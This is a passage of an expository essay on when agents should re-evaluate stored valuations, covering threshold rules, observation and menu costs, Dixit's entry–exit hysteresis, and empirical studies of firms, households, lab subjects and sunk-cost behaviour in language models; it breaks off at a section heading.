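For a single value that moves smoothly, no trigger can improve on the clock by more than a factor of three. According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later studies established that the threshold rule is optimal for a random walk when the average sampling rate is limited and the estimate stays at the last sample. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves a similar result for a controller of a single quantity and extends it to noisy measurements. The extension matters because any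 signal an agent gets of its gap will probably be noisy.

The gain is smaller when an agent re-evaluates several things at once. If one evaluation corrects n independent valuations with the same volatility, and the threshold applies to their combined squared error, the ratio is 1 + 2/n, which is 2 for two valuations and 1.2 for ten. With many valuations, the ups and downs largely average out, so the combined error grows almost predictably. An agent that reviews all its valuations together can therefore re-evaluate on a fixed schedule and lose little, provided that the valuations don't all depend on the same few facts.

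### Paying both to look and to change

In practice an agent may have to pay once to measure its gap and again to change course. The timed rule is then wasteful, because the gap will be too small to be worth correcting at some reviews. The visible-error band doesn't apply either, because the agent can't watch the gap approach the edge.

In the model of Alvarez and colleagues, the agent corrects its valuation at a review only if the gap, z, is beyond a limit in either direction. After a correction, it waits for a time τ̂ before the next review. If z is within the limit, the agent leaves the valuation alone and waits for:

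τ̂ − (z/σ)²

So the larger the gap the agent leaves uncorrected, the sooner it looks again. If it starts with a gap of z and waits τ̂ − z²/σ², the expected squared gap at the next review is z² + (σ²τ̂ − z²), which is σ²τ̂. The agent therefore schedules every review for when the expected squared gap reaches σ²τ̂, which happens sooner if it starts with a larger gap.

To calculate the limit, let x be the limit divided by σ√τ̂, the typical movement between a correction and the next review. Let N(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. When the costs are small, x depends only on their ratio:

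1 = x² × (2φ/ψ + 4[1 − N(x)])

For the credits, looking and changing both cost 0.01, so φ/ψ is 1 and x is about 0.564. The probability that the first review after a correction leads to another correction is 2[1 − N(x)], or about 57 per cent. The expected cost of that review is therefore 0.01 for looking plus 57 per cent of 0.01 for changing, or 0.0157. Alvarez and colleagues show that τ̂ follows the clock formula with this expected cost in place of φ:

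τ̂ = √(2 × 0.0157/0.01) ≈ 1.77 days

The limit is xσ√τ̂, or about 0.075. An agent that finds a gap of 0.05 should leave it and look again after 1.52 days. If the gap is 0.07, it should look again after 1.28 days. A gap of 0.08 is over the limit, so the agent should correct it.

On average, the agent reviews its valuation every 1.7 days and changes it about every three days, at a total cost of about 0.018 a day. If it changed its valuation at every review, its best review interval would be two days, at a total cost of 0.020 a day.

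| Cost of looking | Cost of changing | Wait after a correction | Smallest gap worth correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | None, the agent always sees the gap | 0.157 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.41 days | Any |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.8 days | 0.075 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.1 days | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.2 days | 0.134 |

When looking is costly, the agent corrects smaller errors once it has found them. The limit of 0.075 is less than half the 0.157 at the edge of the visible-error band, although changing costs the same in both cases. An agent that has to pay to look corrects a gap of 0.1 immediately rather than pay again to find out whether it has reached 0.157, whereas an agent that can see its gap for free loses nothing by waiting.

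A cost of changing also makes the agent look less often, because a review is less valuable when it may not lead to a change. In the last row of the table, looking costs only 0.01, yet the agent waits 2.2 days. In the published version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues warn that infrequent observation may be due to a high menu cost instead of a high observation cost. An agent may seldom re-evaluate some means because its plans are hard to change, even if the evaluation itself is easy.

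The formulas are approximations that apply only when looking costs at least about 18 per cent as much as changing, and they tend to make the limit too narrow as that ratio falls. The 0.134 in the last row is therefore the least reliable figure in the table, and 0.075 is probably a slight underestimate as well.

The limit in this model restricts only the errors the agent knowingly leaves in place, so the error can grow to any size between reviews. At the first review after a correction, the error has a standard deviation of 0.133 and exceeds 0.26 in one case in twenty. The largest errors are somewhat bigger than under the timed rule because the agent waits longer.

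The changes also come in bursts. The adjustment hazard is zero for the first 1.77 days. The agent then checks its valuation and changes it with a probability of 57 per cent. If it doesn't change it, it looks again 1.21 to 1.77 days later, depending on the gap it found, so no change is possible until almost three days after the last correction. Later bursts are each more spread out than the one before. An observer who sees a two-day-old valuation can conclude that the agent recently checked it and found it good enough, whereas the agent won't yet have rechecked one that is a day and a half old.

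If the correct value drifts in a known direction, the agent could also change its valuation without looking. Alvarez and colleagues find that this is not worthwhile when the drift is small compared with the cost of changing, so the agent makes all its changes right after a review.

### Using a cheap signal

So far the agent has known its gap either perfectly or not at all between reviews, but most agents have partial knowledge. In the simplest case, a signal reveals part of the movement in the correct value. Suppose the cloud provider's posted price accounts for three-quarters of the variance in a credit's value, and the agent can update its stored valuation from that price at no cost. The movement it can't see then has a volatility of 0.05 instead of 0.1. By the clock formula, the agent should do a full evaluation every 2.83 days, and its total cost falls by half, to 0.0071 a day. This is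 slightly less than the best possible cost with a threshold and no posted price, because the agent no longer pays to correct the part it can see.

Most signals are vaguer than this. A job that runs out of credits suggests that the valuation may be wrong, but not by how much. In Woodford's model of such hints, a firm decides each period, here a month, whether to review its price. A full review costs κ and reveals the best price exactly. Before deciding, the firm can obtain information about its gap at a cost of θ per unit. Woodford measures information as Claude Shannon did, by how much it reduces the firm's uncertainty on average.

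He shows that the firm should buy only a yes-or-no signal about whether this is a good time for a review, because a more detailed signal would cost more and lead to the same decision. An agent can therefore learn that its gap is probably large without already having the fresh valuation that would measure it, which answers the original objection.

The signal can be wrong, and making it more reliable costs more. The firm chooses how strongly the probability of a "yes" should depend on the gap. It stops improving the signal when the extra information would cost as much as the better decisions are worth. Woodford's condition for this point can be written in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a review divided by the probability of no review:

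odds of a review at a given gap = average odds × e^(G/θ)

Here G is the firm's gain from a review at that gap, minus the cost of the review. The odds of a review are above average when G is positive, meaning the review is worthwhile, and below average when G is negative.

The cost of information, θ, determines how sharply the probability of a review changes with G. As θ approaches zero, even a small positive G makes a review almost certain and a small negative G almost rules it out, which gives an Ss rule with a definite threshold. As θ becomes very large, e^(G/θ) approaches 1 at every gap, so the probability of a review becomes the same whatever the gap. This case is called the Calvo model, after Guillermo Calvo, who in 1983 assumed for convenience that every firm has the same chance of changing its price in each period.

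Woodford works out examples in which a review costs the firm half a month's output and its best price typically moves by 6 per cent a month. When the price is already right, a review gains nothing, so G is −κ. The condition then gives the probability of an unnecessary review:

| θ, in months of revenue per unit of information | Average chance of a review in a month | Chance when the price is already right | Information used, as a share of what a perfect decision needs |
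|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 18% | 17% | 0.78% |
| 50 | 25% | 25% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 30% | 30% | 0 |

In Woodford's main case, where θ is 5, a firm whose price is exactly right is almost as likely to review it as the average firm is. Information costs 5 months' revenue per unit, but the firm buys so little that it spends only about 2 per cent of its revenue on it. The cost per unit is so high partly because Woodford assumes that the firm can design a signal containing exactly what it needs, which few agents can do. The agent with the credits gets its hints from by-products of its work, such as failed jobs and invoices, and some of the things that change a credit's value may not show up in them.

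For any θ above zero, the error has no upper limit, because the signal can always miss a gap, but large gaps are less likely to last. Woodford expects that even inattentive firms would notice a dramatic event, so a large enough shock should lead almost all of them to review their prices at once. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2017), in *Monetary Shocks in Models with Observation and Menu Costs*, study how a whole economy responds to a change in monetary policy. A large shock that firms know about makes prices more flexible, and its effect on output gradually vanishes. If the shock is small, or if firms do not know about it, the cost of information makes the effect on output considerably larger. For the credits, an email from the provider announcing that prices have halved is likely to prompt a fresh evaluation the same day, but an unannounced change in the speed of its machines may go unnoticed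 until the next scheduled review.

### Losing track of the date

Woodford's model leads to a constant probability of review, rather than reviews at fixed dates, because it assumes that recalling the time since the last review takes attention, as other information does. The date of the last review is useful only as a clue to the gap, so the firm does better to direct its attention to the gap itself. If recalling the date took no attention, very expensive information would lead to reviews at regular intervals, as in the work of Caballero and Reis.

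A software agent can easily save a date with each valuation, and if it does, fixed intervals are probably the better model. A constant probability fits an agent that re-evaluates a means only when an unrelated event brings it up, such as one that looks at the credits again only when the user asks for a list of expenses.

If nobody tracks the date and reviews instead happen at random, with the same probability each day and T days apart on average, the mean squared error is σ²T, which is twice the error of a fixed schedule and six times that of a threshold. With random reviews, the best average interval for the credits is one day, at a total cost of 0.020 a day.

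The three rules can lead to the same average interval and still produce very different errors. In each row of this table, the agent corrects its valuation of a credit every 1.41 days on average:

| Rule | Mean squared error over time | Gap at correction, exceeded 1 time in 100 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a visible gap | 0.0024 | None, always 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Fixed dates | 0.0071 | 0.31 | No limit |
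| Constant probability | 0.0141 | 0.39 | No limit |

The squared gap grows by σ² a day on average under every rule, so the root-mean-square gap at correction is 0.119 in all three rows. The rules differ in how widely the gaps spread around that figure. Under a constant probability, some valuations last much longer than average by chance, and one correction in a thousand is made at a gap above 0.58. Knowing only how often an agent revises a valuation and the typical size of its revisions is therefore not enough to tell how large the largest might be.

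### Hazards that rise smoothly with the gap

Between a threshold and a constant probability lies a whole range of adjustment hazards. Costain and Nakov (2011), in *Distributional dynamics under smoothly state-dependent pricing*, do not derive the hazard from a cost of information. They start from the assumption that firms are more likely to adjust when adjusting is more valuable, and choose a convenient formula with that property. If L is the gain from adjusting, the probability of adjusting in a given period is:

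p(L) = m/(m + (1 − m)(a/L)^ξ)

When the gain equals a, the probability is m. The number ξ controls how strongly the probability depends on the gain. If ξ is zero, the probability is m at every gap, which is the Calvo model again. As ξ grows without limit, the probability approaches zero when the gain is less than a and one when it is more, as with a fixed menu cost.

Suppose a gap of 0.1 gives the agent with the credits an even chance of adjusting on a given day, and the gain grows with the square of the gap. If ξ is 0.5, the chance of adjusting is 33 per cent at a gap of 0.05 and 67 per cent at 0.2. If ξ is 3, it is under 2 per cent at 0.05 and over 98 per cent at 0.2.

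Costain and Nakov offer two interpretations of their formula. The first is that the cost of changing may vary at random, so a firm with a small gap adjusts only when the cost happens to be low. An AI agent whose computing budget is sometimes idle might behave similarly, but it would still have to know its gap to decide whether changing is worthwhile today, so the original objection applies. The second is that the firm may simply make mistakes, but fewer when they are expensive. This seems closer to how agents use stored valuations, though it doesn't explain how the chance of a mistake comes to depend on a gain that nobody has calculated. Woodford's cheap signal is one possible mechanism.

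The two hazards differ most at the extremes. For any ξ above zero, Costain and Nakov's formula makes adjustment very unlikely when the gap is close to zero. In Woodford's model, an agent sometimes reviews a valuation that is exactly right, which seems unavoidable if the agent doesn't know it is right.

When the gain is large, the odds of a review rise exponentially with the gain in Woodford's model, but only as a power of it in Costain and Nakov's formula. Very large errors can therefore last longer under Costain and Nakov's formula, especially when ξ is small. In the example with the credits, an error of 1.0 has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another day if ξ is 0.5, and a one in a million chance if ξ is 3.

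## Adding the cost of changing course

In the models so far, a correction makes the stored valuation exactly right, at least for the moment. But many decisions that rest on a valuation have only two options. An agent either keeps a reserve of credits or runs without one, and a firm is either in a market or out of it. If conditions reverse after a switch, the agent has to pay again to switch back. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) provides the standard model of this problem, which works out when a firm should enter a market and when it should leave.

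### The idle firm and the active firm

In Dixit's model, a firm can make one unit a year at a running cost of w. It pays k to enter the market and l to leave, and can recover neither. The price, P, follows a random walk in percentage terms, so a 10 per cent move is as likely when the price is high as when it is low. The firm discounts the future at an interest rate of ρ, and it always knows the current price.

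In finance, an option is a right to make a trade on fixed terms, with no obligation to make it. Dixit treats the idle firm and the active firm as options on each other, because each can turn itself into the other by paying the cost of the switch. If the firm expects no growth in the price, their values are:

idle firm: V₀(P) = B × P^β

active firm: V₁(P) = (P − w)/ρ + A × P^(−α)

The idle firm earns nothing, so its whole value is the right to enter, which is worth more when the price is high. The active firm would be worth (P − w)/ρ if it had to run forever. The other term in its value is the right to leave, which becomes more valuable as the price falls. The owner of either firm must earn the interest rate on average, so the exponents β and −α are the two solutions of x(x − 1) = 2ρ/σ².

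That leaves four unknowns: A, B, the price that triggers entry and the price that triggers exit. Value matching and smooth pasting, the two conditions that fixed the edge of the visible-error band, now apply at both triggers:

| Condition | At the entry trigger | At the exit trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Value matching | V₁ = V₀ + k | V₁ = V₀ − l |
| Smooth pasting | V₁ and V₀ have the same slope | V₁ and V₀ have the same slope |

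The four equations determine the four unknowns but have no closed-form solution, so Dixit solves them numerically. In his central case, the running cost is 1, entering costs 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5 per cent and the price has a volatility of 10 per cent a year. If the price never moved, the firm would enter at any price of at least 1.1, which is the running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and leave at any price below 1. With 10 per cent volatility, it enters when the price rises to 1.4667 and leaves when it falls to 0.7657.

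The value functions show why the firm does nothing in between. With these numbers A is about 7.68 and B about 6.36, which are the values of an active and an idle firm at a price of 1. A firm that had to run for ever would be worth nothing at that price, but the active firm is worth 7.68 because it can leave if the price falls and keep the profits if the price rises. Being in the market is therefore worth 1.32 more than being out of it. An idle firm won't pay 4 to gain that 1.32, and an active firm would give it up by leaving, so neither moves.

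### The value of waiting

It is puzzling that the firm does not enter at a price of, say, 1.2, which more than covers all its costs. Dixit explains this by asking what the firm would gain by waiting one period to decide.

Suppose the costs are those of the central case and the price is 1.1. In a year's time the price will rise or fall by 10 per cent, with equal probability, and then stay there. A firm that enters now and stays in makes an average profit of 0.1 a year for ever. This is worth 4, which is what the firm pays to enter, so it gains nothing on balance. If it can leave after a fall, it gains about 0.2.

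Suppose the firm waits a year. If the price rises to 1.21, the firm pays 4 for a profit of 0.21 a year, which is worth 8.4, so it gains 4.4. If the price falls to 0.99, it stays out and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of 4.4, discounted by a year, or about 2.15. The firm gives up one year's profit of 0.1 but avoids the risk of paying 4 for a business that turns out to be worthless.

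For the same reason, an active firm stays in the market at a price of 0.95. It loses 0.05 by staying another year. If the price then rises to 1.045, the firm earns 0.045 a year, worth 1.8, and if the price falls, it can leave. On average, staying gains it about 0.83. A firm that had left would not come back at 1.045, since it would have to pay 4 for profits worth 1.8.

In the central case, the firm tolerates losses of up to 23 per cent of its running cost even though leaving is free. It stays because it would have to pay another 4 to return. The 4 it has already paid does not affect the decision. If the government abolished the entry cost the day after the firm had paid it, the firm should leave as soon as the price fell below 1. If the government banned firms from re-entering, the firm should stay until the price fell to 0.64.

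| Case | Entry trigger | Exit trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost 4, fixed price | 1.1 | 1 |
| Entry cost 4, volatility 10% | 1.4667 | 0.7657 |
| Entry cost 4, volatility 10%, no way back after leaving | – | 0.64 |
| Entry cost 4, volatility 10%, no way out after entering | 1.71 | – |
| Entry cost 0.4, fixed price | 1.01 | 1 |
| Entry cost 0.4, volatility 10% | 1.166 | 0.871 |

The last two rows illustrate the point Dixit stresses most, that even small sunk costs lead to a good deal of hysteresis. With an entry cost of 0.4, which is less than five months' running costs, the firm still waits until the price is 15 per cent above full cost to enter, and stays until the price is 13 per cent below running cost. Cutting the entry cost tenfold shrinks the band tenfold when the price is fixed, but only from 0.70 to 0.30 when the price moves.

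The same is true of choices that aren't all-or-nothing. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) models a firm that can buy or sell any amount of capital but sells it for less than it paid. Even when the two prices differ only slightly, the firm's effective costs of buying and selling capital are closer to those of a firm that can never sell than to those of one that can sell at the full price.

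### The same price, two right answers

At a price of 1.1, two otherwise identical firms with the same information should both stay as they are, even if one is in the market and the other is out. Göcke and Matulaityte (2015), in *Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs*, describe such a firm as a relay, a switch that turns on at one level and off at a lower one. Between the two levels, the firm's state depends on its previous state.

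Göcke and Matulaityte also calculate what switching costs the firm. Each cycle of entry and exit costs k + l, a loss they compare with the heat that iron gives off when it is magnetised and demagnetised. In their simplest case, where the firm looks only one period ahead and faces no uncertainty, the band is exactly k + l wide. Uncertainty widens the band, so the firm ignores more small fluctuations and goes through fewer expensive cycles. They conclude that uncertainty reduces these losses, although it makes the firm look more stubborn.

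The behavior of an agent with stored valuations is therefore a poor guide to what it believes. Two AI agents may agree exactly on what a reserve of credits is worth today, yet one may keep a reserve while the other keeps none.

### A cube-root rule for two courses of action

When switching costs are small, a short formula can replace Dixit's four equations. Let x be the daily gain from one course of action, such as keeping a reserve, over doing without one. When x is negative, the reserve loses money. Suppose x is a random walk with volatility σ, and the agent always knows x. Adopting the reserve costs k and dropping it costs l.

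Let D(x) be the total future advantage of having the reserve already, compared with not having it, for an agent that follows the best policy from now on. An agent with the reserve collects x of this advantage each day. If we ignore discounting, the advantage that remains must fall by x a day on average. Since x has no drift, the average change in D comes only from its curvature and equals σ²/2 times D″(x), the rate at which the slope of D changes. Therefore:

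D″(x) = −2x/σ²

Smooth pasting requires the slope of D to be zero at both triggers. This is possible only if the triggers are equally far from zero, at h and −h, and the slope in between is then (h² − x²)/σ². By value matching, D is k at the upper trigger and −l at the lower one, so it rises by k + l across the band. Adding up the slope from −h to h gives 4h³/(3σ²). Setting the two equal gives:

h = (3σ²(k + l)/4)^(1/3)

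The agent adopts the reserve when doing so would gain h a day and drops it when keeping it loses h a day. The threshold h depends only on the sum of the costs of adopting and dropping the reserve. A cost of adopting the reserve makes the agent slower to drop it, because the agent may have to adopt it again later.

In Dixit's central case, the formula gives a half-width of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for his exact triggers. With an entry cost of 0.4, the formula gives 0.144 and the exact half-width is about 0.148. The formula leaves out interest on the switching costs and assumes that the typical size of a price move is the same at every price level. Both simplifications matter less when the band is narrow.

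The visible-error band followed a fourth-root law because the loss from an error grew with the square of the error. Here the agent is on either the better course or the worse one, and the loss from being on the worse one is proportional to x. This gives a cube-root law, so the width of the band is somewhat more sensitive to the switching cost. If that cost falls by a factor of a thousand, the band narrows tenfold.

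The exact power depends on x being a random walk. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* criticises earlier models for assuming that firms have arbitrary, unchanging beliefs about how prices move, and warns that policy advice based on these models may be misleading. It finds that, for a broad class of price processes, hysteresis can also arise when firms' expectations match the price's actual behaviour. *Increasing Risk* (2014) finds that the area of inaction in Dixit's model is even larger when the price spreads out faster than a random walk. Hysteresis is therefore a more robust result than the cube root, which is best treated as a rough guide to size.

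### How long an agent stays on the worse course

If the daily gain from the cloud-credit agent's reserve has the same volatility as the value of a credit, 0.1 per square root of a day, and building up the reserve and selling it off cost 0.01 in total, the formula gives an h of about 0.042. The agent therefore keeps its reserve until holding it loses about 0.042 a day.

x has to fall by 2h, or 0.084, between adoption and abandonment. The median time is about a day and a half. Roughly one spell in five lasts more than ten days, and one in fifteen lasts more than a hundred. The average length is infinite, because a random walk with no drift sometimes climbs a very long way before it comes back down. The reserve is well worth having during most of a long spell.

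The agent holds a reserve that is losing money for an average of h²/σ² per spell, or about four and a quarter hours. The losses over that time average h³/(3σ²), which is exactly a quarter of k + l whatever the volatility, or 0.0025 for the credits. So an agent that follows the rule pays 0.01 in switching costs for each full cycle and loses another quarter of that by waiting to drop a losing reserve.

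If switching cost 1, a hundred times as much, the agent would not switch until it was losing about 0.2 a day. The median spell would last 34 days, and in an average spell the reserve would lose money for nearly four days. An agent that has built many other plans around its reserve might well face a switching cost of roughly this size.

In Dixit's model the persistence is on another scale. A price that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends up 1 per cent lower, so a price with no expected growth still drifts down in percentage terms, by σ²/2 a year. The average time from entry to exit is therefore:

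ln(1.4667/0.7657)/(σ²/2) = 0.65/0.005 = 130 years

A few very long-lived firms raise this average. Half of the firms leave within about 53 years, and one in twenty within ten. In an average spell, the price is below the running cost for a total of about six and a half years. After a firm leaves, the price has only a 52 per cent chance of ever rising back to the entry trigger. Even with an entry cost of 0.4, the average stay is about 58 years and the median is 14.

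These figures show that an agent's continued use of a means is weak evidence that it has stopped re-evaluating it. For example, a firm that has been in a market for fifty years may have checked the price every morning. The figures are hardly forecasts, since no real market keeps the same volatility for a century.

### Stale, waiting or stuck on the past

Dixit's triggers limit how long his firm persists in a course of action and how much it loses by doing so. They don't limit how wrong an agent's beliefs can be, because his firm always knows the price. An agent that must pay to look, as in the previous section, may not know that its reserve is losing far more than 0.042 a day.

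Suppose that three agents each hold a reserve that now loses 0.03 a day. They look the same from outside, but each has a different reason for holding on. The first could drop its reserve for free, but its valuation is stale: it last evaluated the reserve a week ago and still thinks it is making money. The second knows about the loss and is waiting because switching costs 0.01 in total and the loss has not reached 0.042. Its valuation and its decision are both correct. The third also knows about the loss and could drop the reserve for free, but keeps it because it paid a lot for the credits. This is the *sunk-cost fallacy*, which means treating money already spent as a reason to carry on.

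Asking each agent what its reserve is worth would identify the one that is waiting, since it would give the right answer and a reason for doing nothing. It might not separate the other two, because an agent that wants to justify its past spending may well talk up the reserve. It is safer to change one thing at a time and watch what the agents do:

| Change | Stale valuation | Costly switching | Sunk-cost fallacy |
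|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent the correct current value | Drops the reserve | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Make switching free in both directions | Keeps it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Change only the amount it paid in the past | No effect | No effect | Holds on longer if it paid more |

Each of these tests can go wrong. Making it free to sell the reserve isn't enough if the agent would still have to pay to rebuild it. Announcing that switching is now free might also prompt an agent with a stale valuation to re-evaluate, and it would then drop the reserve because of the new valuation rather than the free switching. And changing the past price must not give the agent evidence about what the credits would sell for now.

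The causes can also occur together, since an agent with a high cost of changing course also checks its valuation less often. Telling such an agent the correct value may not change what it does that day, even though its valuation was badly out of date, because the loss from staying on course is still inside the band.

### What the record of an agent's decisions can reveal

Researchers often can't run such experiments and have only a record of who acted and when. *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance* (Andersen, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) uses such records to study Danish households that didn't refinance their mortgages when doing so would have saved them money. A household that follows the market but finds refinancing a burden will rarely act on a small saving and will reliably act on a large one. If a household seldom thinks about its mortgage, it is unlikely to refinance however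 large the saving, and if it does so twice, the savings may differ between the two occasions.

If the cost of switching is fixed, no household should refinance for the first time at a smaller saving than one it has already passed up. Andersen and colleagues found that households were far from following this rule. They estimated that middle-aged and wealthy households behave as if refinancing were a great burden, while older, poorer and less educated ones are more likely not to consider it at all. The same check would work on an agent's log. If the agent kept its reserve through a loss of 0.06 a day but dropped it at 0.03, a fixed switching cost can't be the whole explanation.

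*Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2021) uses the timing of information instead. Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for people on Medicare, most of them elderly, normally renews a member's plan each year unless the member picks another. A past event, such as a premium increase, may prompt members to look at the alternatives. The other plans' costs for next year can affect only the members who look, because the rest never find out. Data on both therefore make it possible to estimate the effects of inattention and switching costs separately.

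Both mattered. People were more likely to look if they had noticeably overspent in the previous year or if their plan had got worse. They were no more likely to look after developing a chronic illness that needed expensive drugs, although this could make a different plan worth finding. In simulations, Heiss and colleagues found that policies to make people pay attention would be at least as effective as policies to make switching easier. The illness finding is more troubling for stored valuations, because the event that most changed what a plan was worth to its owner did not prompt people to look.

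Neither method detects the sunk-cost fallacy, which is harder to find because people who have spent more usually have better prospects too. Someone who pays more for a thing probably expected more from it. Those who expect little tend to give up early, so the people who have invested longest are mostly those with the best reasons to go on. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that a selection effect of this kind undermines a well-known report that humans, mice and rats all commit the fallacy. An agent that maximises its reward can produce the same data.

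A good test therefore needs past spending to vary for reasons unrelated to prospects. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, found such a case in company takeovers paid for with a fixed number of the buyer's shares. If the stock market rises between agreement and completion, the buyer pays more in dollars for the same business. Guenzel found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these accidental cost changes reduced the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8 to 9 per cent.

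Dixit's firm would not behave like this, because having paid a higher price changes neither its future profits nor its future switching costs. A rising market might have improved the prospects of the business as well as raising the price, so Guenzel tested market movements that did not affect what the buyer paid, either because they came after completion or because the contract fixed the price in dollars. These movements had no effect. The effect of the price paid shrank by 30 to 50 per cent once the chief executive who had made the deal stepped down, which suggests that much of it comes from the executive rather than the firm.

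People do not always err in this direction, however. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, reproduced the usual fallacy when they asked subjects about imaginary scenarios, but when real money was at stake, subjects who had invested more were less likely to continue. Persistence after a large investment is therefore weak evidence of the fallacy unless someone has ruled out the other two explanations.

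Past spending is easy to vary for AI agents, since it may be only a sentence in a prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B business projects with and without a statement of earlier investment. With the prospects unchanged, the statement had no effect on whether the model continued. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide $20 million between two divisions of a company. The model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million when it had picked that division itself in an earlier round, and slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had picked it.

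The model did much worse when it worked with another copy of itself. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they increased their commitment to the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another experiment, Barkett and colleagues cast the model as an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, and it put 69 per cent of the new money there. But the executive also held stock options tied to that division and feared losing the job, so the model may have been responding to what the character stood to gain or lose in future. A test of this would have to vary how much the executive had already spent while keeping the options and the threat to the job the same.

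## Testing the rules against firms and laboratory subjects

The formulas describe what an agent should do. To test whether anyone does this, a researcher needs to know how wrong each decision was when the agent changed it or left it alone. Price records don't contain this information, since a price that has stayed at €10 for a year may be exactly right or badly wrong.

### Belgian manufacturers

Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and During Inflation Surges*, avoid the problem by estimating the best price itself. They use quarterly records of 4,974 Belgian manufacturers from 1999 to 2023, which cover 80 to 90 per cent of the sector. They add each firm's spending on materials and services, from VAT declarations, to its wage bill, from social security declarations, and divide the total by output. They treat this average cost as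 proportional to the cost of making one more unit.

A firm's target price depends half on this cost and half on its competitors' prices, since a firm that raises its price alone loses customers. The gap is the difference between the target and the firm's price in the previous quarter. Gagliardone and colleagues subtract each firm's usual gap and its industry's seasonal pattern from this difference, because they can't observe what markup a firm considers normal.

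In Belgium, even firms with a gap of about zero have an 18.8 per cent chance of changing their price in a given quarter, whereas under a sharp threshold no firm with a small gap would do so. The chance rises roughly with the square of the gap. On the fitted curve, a gap of 5 per cent adds less than one percentage point, 20 per cent adds about 10 points and 40 per cent adds about 41. The curve is steeper when the price is too low than when it is too high, so firms raise prices more readily than they cut them.

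Because the curve is so flat near zero, firms in normal times look almost as if they followed the Calvo model, which economists also class as time-dependent and in which a lottery decides which firms change their prices. Before the pandemic, 29 per cent of firms changed their price in an average quarter. If a lottery had picked them, each extra 1 per cent of gap would have raised the average price change by 0.29 per cent. Gagliardone and colleagues find that the actual increase was 0.27 per cent in the middle half of the distribution of gaps and 0.43 per cent in the tails.

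The Calvo lottery does not describe firms' pricing well after a large shock. In the second quarter of 2022, firms' costs rose by an average of 6.2 per cent, and 63 per cent of firms changed their price. When costs fell by 3.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 43 per cent did. A Calvo model given the actual changes in costs explains only about two-thirds of the surge in inflation and misses the rapid fall in late 2023. A menu-cost model with the same inputs tracks both, although its firms return to their normal frequency of price changes sooner than real firms did.

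The measured curve can't explain the 63 per cent on its own. It reaches 63 per cent only at a gap of about 42 per cent, three times the standard deviation of gaps in 2020–2023. Gagliardone and colleagues warn that measuring the gap with error and pooling firms that behave differently both make the curve look flatter than it is. Their menu-cost model matches the data only with a much steeper curve. A rough calculation from the model's average frequency of price changes and its spread of gaps makes that curve about five times as steep as the measured one.

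Firms may also have changed their rule. Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Why inflation may respond faster to big shocks* that the inflation shock changed how UK firms set prices as well as the prices themselves, and describe a rise in state-dependent pricing. If so, a hazard estimated in calm years would be wrong afterwards even if the gap had been measured without error.

It is less clear why a firm with no gap would change its price at all. The Belgian menu-cost model assumes that firms always know their gap and sometimes get a chance to change their price for free. These free changes account for about two-thirds of all changes in normal times. Woodford's inattentive firms would also sometimes change their price when the gap is zero, because they sometimes review a price that is already right. The Belgian records contain what firms did and what they should have charged, but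 not what they knew, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Random walks in the laboratory

A laboratory researcher sets the costs and the volatility and knows what each subject can see. Magnani, Gorry and Oprea (2016), in *Time and State Dependence in an Ss Decision Experiment*, gave subjects almost the same problem that the visible-error formula solves. Each subject ran a company whose ideal price moved up or down at random five times a second, for example by 0.75 points. Subjects earned less the further their price was from the ideal, and could press the space bar at any time to pay a fixed cost and close the gap.

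Both prices and the current profit stayed on the screen throughout. In the instructions' example, each move had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending the round, so an average round lasted 40 seconds and subjects couldn't plan for its end. Magnani and colleagues ran a baseline version and a more volatile one, in which the best threshold was further out.

On average, subjects adjusted at gaps very close to the best threshold. But they didn't keep to an inaction band. They sometimes paid to correct small gaps and sometimes let large ones pass, so part of their timing had little to do with the gap. Magnani and colleagues explain this by a subjective observation cost, meaning that subjects behaved as if they had to pay to look at the screen, though looking was free. Their estimates of this cost explain, at least qualitatively, the difference in time dependence between the two versions.

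An average gap at correction close to the threshold is weaker evidence for the threshold rule than it sounds. If the agent with the cloud credits sees its gap for free, it corrects every error at exactly 0.157. If it pays 0.01 to look and 0.01 to change, it corrects any gap over 0.075 that it happens to find, and the formulas for that case give an average gap at correction of about 0.158. The averages are nearly identical and only the spread of the corrections differs, so a test of whether an agent follows a threshold should look at the spread.

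The subjects also had little reason to learn the exact threshold, since the small extra cost of a slightly wrong band would be hard to notice in a 40-second round.

Magnani and colleagues told their subjects the cost of adjusting, which real agents often have to work out for themselves. In a follow-up experiment reported in *State Dependent Price Setting Rules Under Implicit Thresholds*, LeBlanc, Civelli and colleagues had subjects earn money by completing small tasks. To update their price, subjects had to do a different task, so each update cost them the production they gave up in the meantime.

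These subjects also behaved as if they had a noisy threshold, but it was too close to zero. They updated too often, and produced and earned less than they could have. The error was about the same in calm and volatile environments, so LeBlanc and colleagues attribute it to the form of the cost, which busy subjects underestimated. An AI agent that spends its own working time on replanning might make the same mistake, which would make its inaction band narrower than the formula predicts.

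### Revising an estimate when revision is free

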